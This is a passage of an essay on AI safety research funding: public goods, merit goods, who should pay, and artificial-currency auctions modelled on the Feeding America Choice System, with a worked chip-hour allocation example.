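- In a best-shot problem, one breakthrough is enough for everybody. Funders would concentrate access on a few teams with the best chance of finding it, and make sure the result spreads.

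A common objection is that people use "public good" loosely to mean "good for the public". A kidney transplant is good for people but is a private good in the economic sense, while instructions for making a weapon are non-rival, and non-excludable once online, but harmful to publish. Within a few lines, Dubai Future Foundation's *The Global 50 (2024)* (2024) calls AI generally a poor candidate for a public good, partly because it needs continual funding for tuning and support, but recommends using it "for the public good". Needing continual funding doesn't prevent something from being a public good, since national defence needs it too.

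Using "public good" loosely can turn a description into a demand. Blomquist and colleagues write that calling AI safety a global public good would imply that safety knowledge should be universally accessible. Universal access may be a good policy, but the definition only covers whether exclusion is practical, so it can't establish that a company should open its model.

Another objection is that some safety work benefits one firm commercially. Customers will pay for a more reliable model, so developers have a reason to improve reliability without public money. Companies can also describe ordinary product improvements as safety work, which critics call safety-washing. Companies may invest less in safety advances if they expect to have to share all of them. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that treating safety as everyone's responsibility could make leading developers less accountable for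 their own models.

Some findings are dangerous to publish. Kembery and colleagues note that releasing more information about powerful models, such as their internal chains of thought, might make their safeguards easier to bypass. Published findings are so useful because they are non-excludable, but this also means that attackers can read them.

Researchers can delay publication until companies have fixed a flaw, or report how serious it is without explaining how to exploit it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive advances through trusted intermediaries. This makes the finding a club good, but the protection it provides can still be a public good. If every major developer fixes a flaw after a confidential warning, their users are safer even if they never hear about it. The publication condition should allow these delays and limits on disclosure, as long as someone other than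 the companies decides what is too dangerous to release. Otherwise a company could use danger as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

### Merit goods

Free access can be justified even when it doesn't lead to a public good. Musgrave used the term "merit wants" for needs too important to a community to be left to the market. His first examples of merit goods, which meet these needs, were school lunches, healthcare and housing for the poor. A school lunch is a private good, because only one child can eat it and the school could refuse to serve anyone who doesn't pay. A community that provides it for free has decided that children should eat regardless of what their parents can afford.

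A government could decide that independent researchers should be able to examine the AI systems people depend on, however little money the researchers have. That decision would justify supporting a beginner whose first project may produce nothing worth publishing, or a researcher in a country with few chips.

The merit-good argument is less convincing for researchers than for hungry children, because a child needs lunch for her own sake, while a researcher needs access in order to protect other people. The funder still has to judge how much protection her work would provide, and anyone who wants a subsidy can claim that their project has merit. Calling access a merit good also doesn't help the funder decide how much to provide, whereas Samuelson's condition at least gives a reason to stop after the second round of testing.

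Desmarais-Tremblay argues that Musgrave introduced merit goods to cover government services that self-interest couldn't justify. The merit argument best suits modest programmes with a social aim, such as training new researchers. The case for a large evaluation budget would be more convincing if it identified who would use the results.

### Who should pay?

Knowing that something is a public good doesn't settle who should provide it. In Econlib's *Which Goods Should Be Public*, Buchanan treats that as a separate question, though he expects the theory of public goods to help answer it. Economists also disagree about how to divide the cost. *Retrospectives* (Marciano, 2021) explains that Buchanan wanted each person to pay exactly what they were willing to pay, while Samuelson relied on a judgement about the welfare of society as a whole.

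A government can prevent free riding within its own country by taxing everyone who benefits. But when a finding protects the whole world, each country gets only part of the benefit, so its government is likely to spend too little. Governments also have other priorities. American federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and most public compute pools serve every kind of AI research. A government that wanted to fund safety work would also have to judge which projects were worthwhile, and Buchanan warned that officials often lack the information and incentives to choose well.

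AI companies create many of the risks, so it seems fair for them to pay for some of the research. One way would be a levy on their revenue. At 0.1%, a levy on $50 billion would raise $50 million a year, enough for more than 1,600 evaluations at $30,000 each. An independent fund would have to spend the money, so companies couldn't choose their own critics. Developers might pass the cost on to customers or move work to a country without the levy. Blomquist and colleagues discuss the second problem, which they call regulatory flight, for AI regulation in general.

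A government could instead require companies to open their models to qualified researchers. This could secure access when a company refuses to sell it, which extra money can't do. Kembery and colleagues doubt that companies have the right incentives to manage access responsibly. They recommend that governments consider requiring good practice by law, but they don't propose a general right of access for researchers. The requirement would need precise terms, or companies could comply by offering an old model with a low rate limit. Researchers would also still need money for salaries and, unless the law covered their cost, for tokens.

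Companies could also fund more research voluntarily, but they might not publish all of it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people would take on. This is one anonymous account of one company, but reviews like these could keep people from starting projects that might have produced a public good.

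Philanthropists don't have to wait for a law or for other donors. A donor who cares enough about AI risk will pay for an evaluation even if everyone else free rides, as the largest beneficiary does in Olson's privileged group. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, its own main funder, put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and the article's publication. Philanthropists can support work that would embarrass a government or a company, but they can't compel anyone to provide access to a model. Transformer also reports that the field's small circle of funders and researchers often know one another socially, so a few people's opinions can determine which questions get money.

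The best source of funding depends on the work. Companies should pay for tests of their own products. Philanthropists are best placed to fund urgent or unpopular projects, because they can act quickly and don't need a majority to agree. Taxes or a levy make more sense for replications and shared testing methods, because few of the many people who will use them have a reason to buy them.

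## Can price and need be combined?

Whoever pays for safety researchers' chips and tokens still has to divide them among teams. Selling them at a market price favours teams with money, while a committee has to judge urgency from application forms. An alternative is to give teams an artificial currency, points they can use to bid for computing time but can't exchange for money. This removes the advantage of wealth, and teams with greater needs can be given more points.

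### Computer time at Harvard

In the 1960s, users of Harvard's PDP-1, a shared computer, bid for time on it in such a currency. Ivan Sutherland described the auction in a 1968 paper. In *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (2008), AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues call it a futures market, meaning that users bid for time in advance. They know of no earlier market for computing time.

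Users received different amounts of the currency depending on how important their projects were, and the price of computer time rose and fell with demand. Users with small budgets could still afford the machine at hours when few others wanted it, and those with large budgets had a reason to avoid popular hours when a quiet one would do. Someone had to decide which projects mattered most, but nobody had to find out whether a particular experiment could wait.

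Monthly allowances of computer time often cause usage to fluctuate over the month, for example because people rush to use their hours before they expire. Sutherland reported that his auction avoided this, though *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011) notes that users had to learn over time how to bid properly.

Levinthal (1974), in *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources*, suggested a simpler scheme than a "currency", which was to sort the users of a shared Stanford computer into about three priority classes. The top class would contain the main projects of the users most central to the computer's purpose, and would be small enough for the machine to handle. These classes are easy to run, but when only one of two top-class jobs can wait, they don't show which one.

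In the 2000s, AuYoung and colleagues tried currencies on two research systems. Bellagio ran for six months on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of shared computers, and Mirage allocated time on a network of sensors. Both gave users budgets according to their priority and redistributed the currency that users spent. But such markets have remained rare. In *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed that such projects recur every few years without catching on. One reason, according to AuYoung and colleagues, is that many users aren't comfortable putting a price on their work and may prefer a simple queue, even if it serves them slightly worse.

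### From a queue to an auction for food

The strongest evidence for artificial currencies comes from food banks. Feeding America, a non-profit, distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States. Until 2005 it allocated the food by queue. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) explains how the queue worked and how a committee that included Prendergast replaced it.

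Each food bank's place in the queue depended on how much food it had received compared with a measure of need, roughly the number of poor people in its area. When a truckload arrived, Feeding America offered it to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to accept. The food bank lost its place even if it refused the load.

The queue was fair by its own standard, since a food bank with 1% more need received about 1% more food. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the food they got elsewhere. For example, it once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

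Selling the food for money would have shown which food banks wanted it most, but it would also have favoured those that were good at raising funds. So the committee invented a currency called shares, which food banks could spend only on food from Feeding America. Many food bank directors distrusted the idea. "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," said John Arnold, a committee member who later became one of the system's keenest users.

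The new Choice System works in four steps:

1. Each food bank starts with shares in proportion to its need.
2. Feeding America posts the available truckloads at least two hours before each of two daily auctions.
3. Food banks submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder for each load pays what it bid.
4. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day in proportion to need.

To protect small food banks, the committee let them buy a truckload jointly or borrow shares without interest. Sealed bids also prevent a large food bank from assigning an employee to outbid everyone at the last second. Food banks can bid negative amounts for loads that nobody wants, so they receive shares for taking them.

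Feeding America soon learned from the prices about differences it hadn't known existed. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fruit and vegetables. Food banks with plenty of local donations bought small amounts of popular food and left some shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Food banks with fewer local donations got 66% more of the cheaper kinds of food and 10% more of the expensive kinds than they had under the old system.

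Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the reallocation made the food 21% more valuable, a gain of $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by collecting food from closer to home, and small ones received 72% more pounds per client than large ones. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds, though Prendergast (2015) warned in a draft that it was hard to tell how much of the rise the new system caused.

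A second economist, Altmann, used bidding records from 2014 to 2017 to simulate the old queue. *Choice by Design* estimates that the change was as valuable as 32.7% more food, and that about 88% of food banks were better off. An earlier version put the gain at 17.1%, so the size depends heavily on the model, but all of these estimates are large and positive. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) found food banks still bidding twice a day.

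Altmann also found that letting food banks show how much they wanted each load produced 36% of the gain, and allocating many loads at the same time produced 48%. A computing centre could allocate many slots at the same time without any currency, by publishing all of next month's chip-hours at once and letting teams choose among them instead of offering each slot to the next team in line.

Safety research differs from food banking in two relevant ways. Prendergast thinks the system works partly because food arrives constantly and food banks exist for decades, so one that loses a bid today can spend its shares tomorrow. An evaluator facing a release date can't wait, and a doctoral student may leave before he can use the shares he has saved. Feeding America could also base its budgets on the number of poor people in each area, but no one has a comparable figure for the harm a safety project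 would prevent.

### Equal budgets

If nobody can measure need reliably, an allocator could give everyone the same budget of artificial money. The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser described such a scheme in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (1979). Each person spends the money on chances of getting a position, and the organiser sets prices so that the chances people buy add up to the places available.

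Suppose three teams each need one week on a model. There is one week on an unreleased model, one on an older model and one on a small open model. All three teams rank the weeks in that order, but the third team would be nearly as happy with the older model as with the unreleased one. The table shows each team's rating of each of the three weeks, from 0 to 100.

| Team | Unreleased model | Older model | Small open model | Average value from a plain lottery | Average value with 100 points each |
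|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 0 | 37 | 50 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 0 | 37 | 50 |
| Third | 100 | 80 | 0 | 60 | 80 |

If each team has 100 points, the market clears when the unreleased model costs 200 points, the older model costs 100 and the open model is free. The first two teams each buy a 50% chance of getting the unreleased model, and the one that loses the draw gets the open model. The third team buys the older model outright. Every team does better than if the organiser assigned the three weeks at random.

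No team envies another's result, because each could have bought the same thing. But in a group this small, a team might lie about its ratings to change the prices. That gets harder as the group grows, because each team has less effect on prices.

When people have exactly equal budgets and want whole bundles of things, there may be no price that balances supply and demand. Suppose two teams have 100 points each and both need the only free cluster for a full month. Both can afford it at any price up to 100, and neither can at a higher price. Eric Budish's *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (2011), which deals with problems such as assigning courses to students, proposes giving people slightly different budgets and accepting prices that only approximately balance supply and demand. If one team has 101 points and the other has 100, only the first can buy the cluster at a price of 101. The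 extra point decides who gets the cluster, so the organiser should assign that point at random.

Equal budgets correct for differences in wealth but ignore urgency, and Weitzman's ideal allocation has the same limitation. Equal budgets work best for requests that a committee couldn't rank with much confidence.

### What lotteries and queues reward

In the example, the first two teams took a gamble because they cared much more about the unreleased model than about the older one. *Who Cares More?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, studies the general case, in which people rank goods similarly but differ in how strongly they prefer them. It finds that the best allocation may give some people a lottery between a high-ranked and a low-ranked good. When the allocator can't observe how strong people's preferences are, its best rule always includes such lotteries.

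A lottery of this kind works without money because teams choose differently according to what they care about. The third team would have got an average value of 50 instead of 80 if it had chosen the gamble, and the first team would have got 10 instead of 50 if it had taken the older model, so neither gains by pretending to have the other's preferences. In some cases the result is the same as if the allocator had known everyone's preferences from the start.

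The best rule may also leave some services, such as chip-hours, unused, because making one option worse can stop people from choosing it when the allocator meant it for somebody else. These lotteries only reveal how intensely people want something. They can sort teams with equally urgent claims, but a team with no urgent claim might also accept a gamble because its researchers are enthusiastic.

A plain lottery gives every applicant the same chance, so it costs little to run and doesn't favor applicants who are richer or apply sooner. But a team that barely wants the chips is as likely to get them as one that can't continue without them. Teams that can send several applications have an advantage unless the allocator checks for duplicates.

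A queue, which replaced the lottery in OpenAI's ChatGPT scheme for academics, favours people who apply early and are able to wait. Waiting rations access as a price does, but nobody receives what the waiting teams give up. If ten teams each lose twenty days of work waiting for a cluster, the 200 lost days benefit no one, whereas the points a team spends in an auction can go back to the other teams. *Pricing computer services* therefore includes the value of users' time when it works out how much a computing centre should charge and how much capacity it should have.

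Queues can also make people take things they don't need. Altmann estimates that food banks were about three times more willing to accept a load under the old system, because they didn't know when the next offer would come. A research team whose turn on a cluster has arrived has the same reason to run something, even if its experiment isn't ready.

### A commons without merit review

A proposal for an AI safety research commons would pool computing time, datasets and fine-tuned models, and let a defined community of researchers use them for free, without bidding or submitting projects to a committee for review. Its author compares it to a universal basic income, which everyone receives without having to prove they deserve it.

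The proposal relies partly on Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered among many people, because a commons gives resources directly to the people who have that knowledge. A commons could also help researchers who would never have applied for a grant. And if students, journalists and independent scholars all use it, more people will defend it against budget cuts.

A commenter objected that without a gate, almost all the resources would go to projects the donor wouldn't approve of. The commenter also pointed out that even a basic income limits how much each person gets.

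For example, suppose a commons shares 10,000 chip-hours a month equally among 1,000 members, and only 100 of them work on safety. Safety research gets 1,000 chip-hours. At October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour, the donor pays $27.40 for each chip-hour that goes to the safety research it meant to fund.

The author accepted that the commons needed gates to prevent both harm and dilution, the drift of resources to other work. A fixed ration per person could prevent harm, because nobody would get enough computing time to do much damage, but it wouldn't prevent dilution. The author therefore added a gate by type, because selective access can support safety research while limiting misuse. Neither gate involves judging whether a particular project deserves support.

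The gate by type would work better for some resources than for others. A tool for reading a model's activations will mostly attract people who study how models work, so few people would use it for other purposes. Chip-hours are useful to almost anyone who trains a model, so a commons that offers them would need a stricter test of who belongs to the community. That test could easily become the merit review that the author wanted to avoid.

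### Access to models instead of chips

Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that NAIRR, the American research pool then being planned, should give academics access to trained models as well as chips and data. Under their proposal, researchers could spend their computing budgets on API access to models hosted by NAIRR or by companies.

Cost was a large part of the argument. Google's PaLM, then a leading language model, cost an estimated $9 million to $17 million to train, while a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 probably needed less than $100 of computing. Anderljung and colleagues calculated that the roughly $9.5 million needed to train one large model could give each of some 19,000 American doctoral students in AI five times as much computing as that study used.

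Those prices are now out of date, and an agent evaluation can easily cost far more than $100. But model access is still the better option for anyone who wants to study an existing model instead of building one. An API also lets a host monitor how its models are used and restrict those that are easy to misuse. Anderljung and colleagues expected outsiders would also be able to examine a model's inner workings remotely without receiving its weights.

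They thought the biggest challenge would be persuading developers to take part, and suggested offering companies compensation or strong protection for their secrets. The NAIRR pilot includes some donated model access, but each company decides what to offer. A fund that lets researchers choose between chips and models still combines price and need usefully, because reviewers set each team's budget and the team sees what each option costs before spending it.

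### Permission to use internal models

An artificial currency can't help when a developer refuses outsiders access, so researchers who worry about the model access gap have proposed other remedies.

One option is for companies to publish their policies on outside access. At present, an employee who wants to give an outsider special access apparently has to negotiate each case separately. A company could still change a published policy, but outsiders would notice if it became stricter, and new models would fall under it by default. The danger is that a company would adopt whatever rule is easiest to defend as impartial, which might allow less access than the exceptions its staff now make.

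Another proposal is a dedicated organisation that negotiates for many safety groups. It would know each company's rules and whom to contact, and it could help small groups meet security requirements. Beginners without contacts at a company would gain most. Established groups might do better on their own. The organisation would also need skilled people who have other important work. If a company offered it only ten places, it would have to choose which of its clients got them.

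Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a class of "pseudo-employees" who would have many of an employee's privileges, but no shares in the company. They might get a company laptop and access to internal messages and the best internal models. There is a precedent in banking, where some regulators work full-time in a bank's offices. The METR staff at Anthropic already have something similar, but their job is to assess the company. Pseudo-employees could also use its models to speed up their own research.

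This could never serve everyone. If a company with 5,000 employees let pseudo-employees make up 5% of its workforce, it would have room for 250. They would probably have to sign strict confidentiality agreements and could work with only one company at a time. A researcher who wants to criticise that company in public may therefore be better off using a worse model without those restrictions.

### A design for 10,000 chip-hours

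An allocator could combine small rations, an emergency reserve and an auction in artificial currency. Suppose a funder rents 10,000 H100 chip-hours a month for safety research on open-weight models. This is equivalent to running about fourteen chips continuously and costs $27,400 at October's transaction price. The funder divides 20% of the hours equally, reserves 20% for urgent requests and auctions the other 60%. These percentages are illustrative. No AI company or public funder appears to run such a scheme for frontier models.

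Five invented teams use the chips:

- Alder tests whether AI agents behave dangerously when nobody is watching.
- Birch studies the mechanisms behind deception.
- Cedar consists of two doctoral students who replicate published findings.
- Dogwood investigates attacks in which criminals use AI models.
- Elm is a wealthy laboratory that wants to try more ideas.

An independent panel reviews each team once a year, using the tests of harm, deadline, substitute and quantity, and gives it a weight from 1 to 3. Elm gets a 1 because it can easily rent chips elsewhere, and Cedar does too because its work can usually wait. Each team starts with 1,200 points multiplied by its weight.

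In the auction, each team says how many hours it wants and the most it would pay per hour. The funder fills the highest bids first until it has allocated all 6,000 hours. Every winner pays the lowest successful bid for each hour.

| Team | Weight | Points | Hours requested | Highest price per hour | Hours won | Points paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 1 | 1,200 | 400 | 3.00 | 400 | 400 |
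| Birch | 2 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 2.00 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Alder | 3 | 3,600 | 2,000 | 1.80 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Dogwood | 3 | 3,600 | 1,600 | 1.50 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Elm | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.00 | 800 | 800 |

The four highest bidders take 5,200 hours. Elm gets the remaining 800, and its bid sets the clearing price at 1 point. Cedar has one of the smallest budgets but gets everything it asked for, because it wanted only a few hours and was willing to spend all its points on them.

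Halfway through the month, Dogwood discovers that criminals are using an open model to attack hospitals, and draws 1,500 hours from the reserve. Nobody else has an emergency, so in the last week the funder shares the other 500 hours equally.

| Team | Equal ration | Urgent reserve | Unused reserve | Auction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 400 | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Birch | 400 | 0 | 100 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
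| Cedar | 400 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| Dogwood | 400 | 1,500 | 100 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Elm | 400 | 0 | 100 | 800 | 1,300 |

Elm gets 13% of the 10,000 hours, though it could have bought all of them in an auction for dollars. It can rent more on the open market. The funder then returns the 6,000 spent points to the teams in proportion to their weights. Alder starts the next month with 3,400 points and Elm with 1,000.

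The design still requires judgement. The panel's weights largely determine the auction's results, so teams will exaggerate at the annual review instead of in every request. This is an improvement, because the panel has more time for each team at the review and can check how the team used last year's hours. The pool is worth only $27,400 a month, so a long monthly application would soon cost more than it saved. If each team spent two hours a month on its bids, at $50 an hour, bidding would use up about 2% of the pool's value.

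With only five teams, one bidder can move the price. Elm could have bid a tenth of a point and still won its 800 hours, because nobody else wanted them. Everyone's price would have fallen with Elm's bid and would no longer have reflected how scarce the hours were. People do manipulate markets that use artificial money. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012) cites a study of a real computing auction in which users manipulated the outcome, for example by splitting one bid into several. A minimum price would reduce the problem, though having more bidders would reduce it further.

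### If a team hoards its points

Saving points is often sensible. Alder might skip a few auctions to save for one very large run in April. But the funder keeps giving Alder 30% of the points the other teams spend, so its balance grows while theirs shrink.

Suppose Alder stays out of the auction for three months. The other four teams want all 6,000 hours each month and spend 1 point for each hour, for as long as their points last.

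| | Alder's points | The other teams' points |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3,600 | 8,400 |
| After one month | 5,400 | 6,600 |
| After two months | 7,200 | 4,800 |
| After three months | 8,640 | 3,360 |

In the third month, the others have only 4,800 points left, so the price falls to 0.80. If all five teams then spend everything they have in April, the price rises to 2 points and Alder gets 4,320 hours. That is 72% of the hours auctioned, compared with the 30% its weight would normally give it. The other teams had more hours than usual during the winter, but that doesn't help them much if they all have urgent work in April.

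To limit hoarding, Feeding America stops giving shares to a food bank once it holds 200,000. If the funder stopped giving Alder points at 5,400, the other teams would have 6,600 between them, and Alder would get 2,700 hours in April, or 45% of the total. Bellagio and Mirage instead taxed savings above a user's baseline and redistributed the proceeds. A 20% tax would take 360 of the 1,800 extra points Alder held after the first month.

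Both rules also penalise a team that is saving its points for one big experiment. The funder could let the team apply for an exemption, or it could sell the team compute hours for a later month. Selling in advance would return the team's points to circulation and let other teams know which month will be busy.

### If a team falsely claims urgency

Suppose Elm declares an emergency in the first week and draws 1,000 hours from the reserve for ordinary work. When Dogwood needs 1,500 hours for the hospital attacks, only 1,000 are left.

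If the funder's auditor finds out, the funder could charge Elm twice the auction price for those hours, or 2,000 points. Elm has 1,000 points at the start of the next month, so the charge would leave it 1,000 points in debt. Feeding America makes borrowers repay their debts with at least half of the shares they later receive. If Elm kept receiving about 600 points a month and repaid half of them, clearing the debt would take more than three months.

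A double charge deters Elm only if the auditor catches more than half of all false claims. If the auditor catches exactly half, the average penalty is 1,000 points, the same as the hours' auction price. Elm may not care much about points, because it can rent chips with its own money. Losing the right to use the reserve would be a more serious penalty, since Elm might one day have a real emergency.

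The auditor should ask whether the team had good evidence when it made the claim, not whether the danger turned out to be real. Otherwise a team that suspects an attack might stay silent until it is certain. The funder can also limit the damage before any audit by letting a team draw only 500 hours immediately and requiring it to show its evidence to get more. Under that rule, Elm's false claim would have left 1,500 hours in the reserve, enough for Dogwood to finish its investigation.
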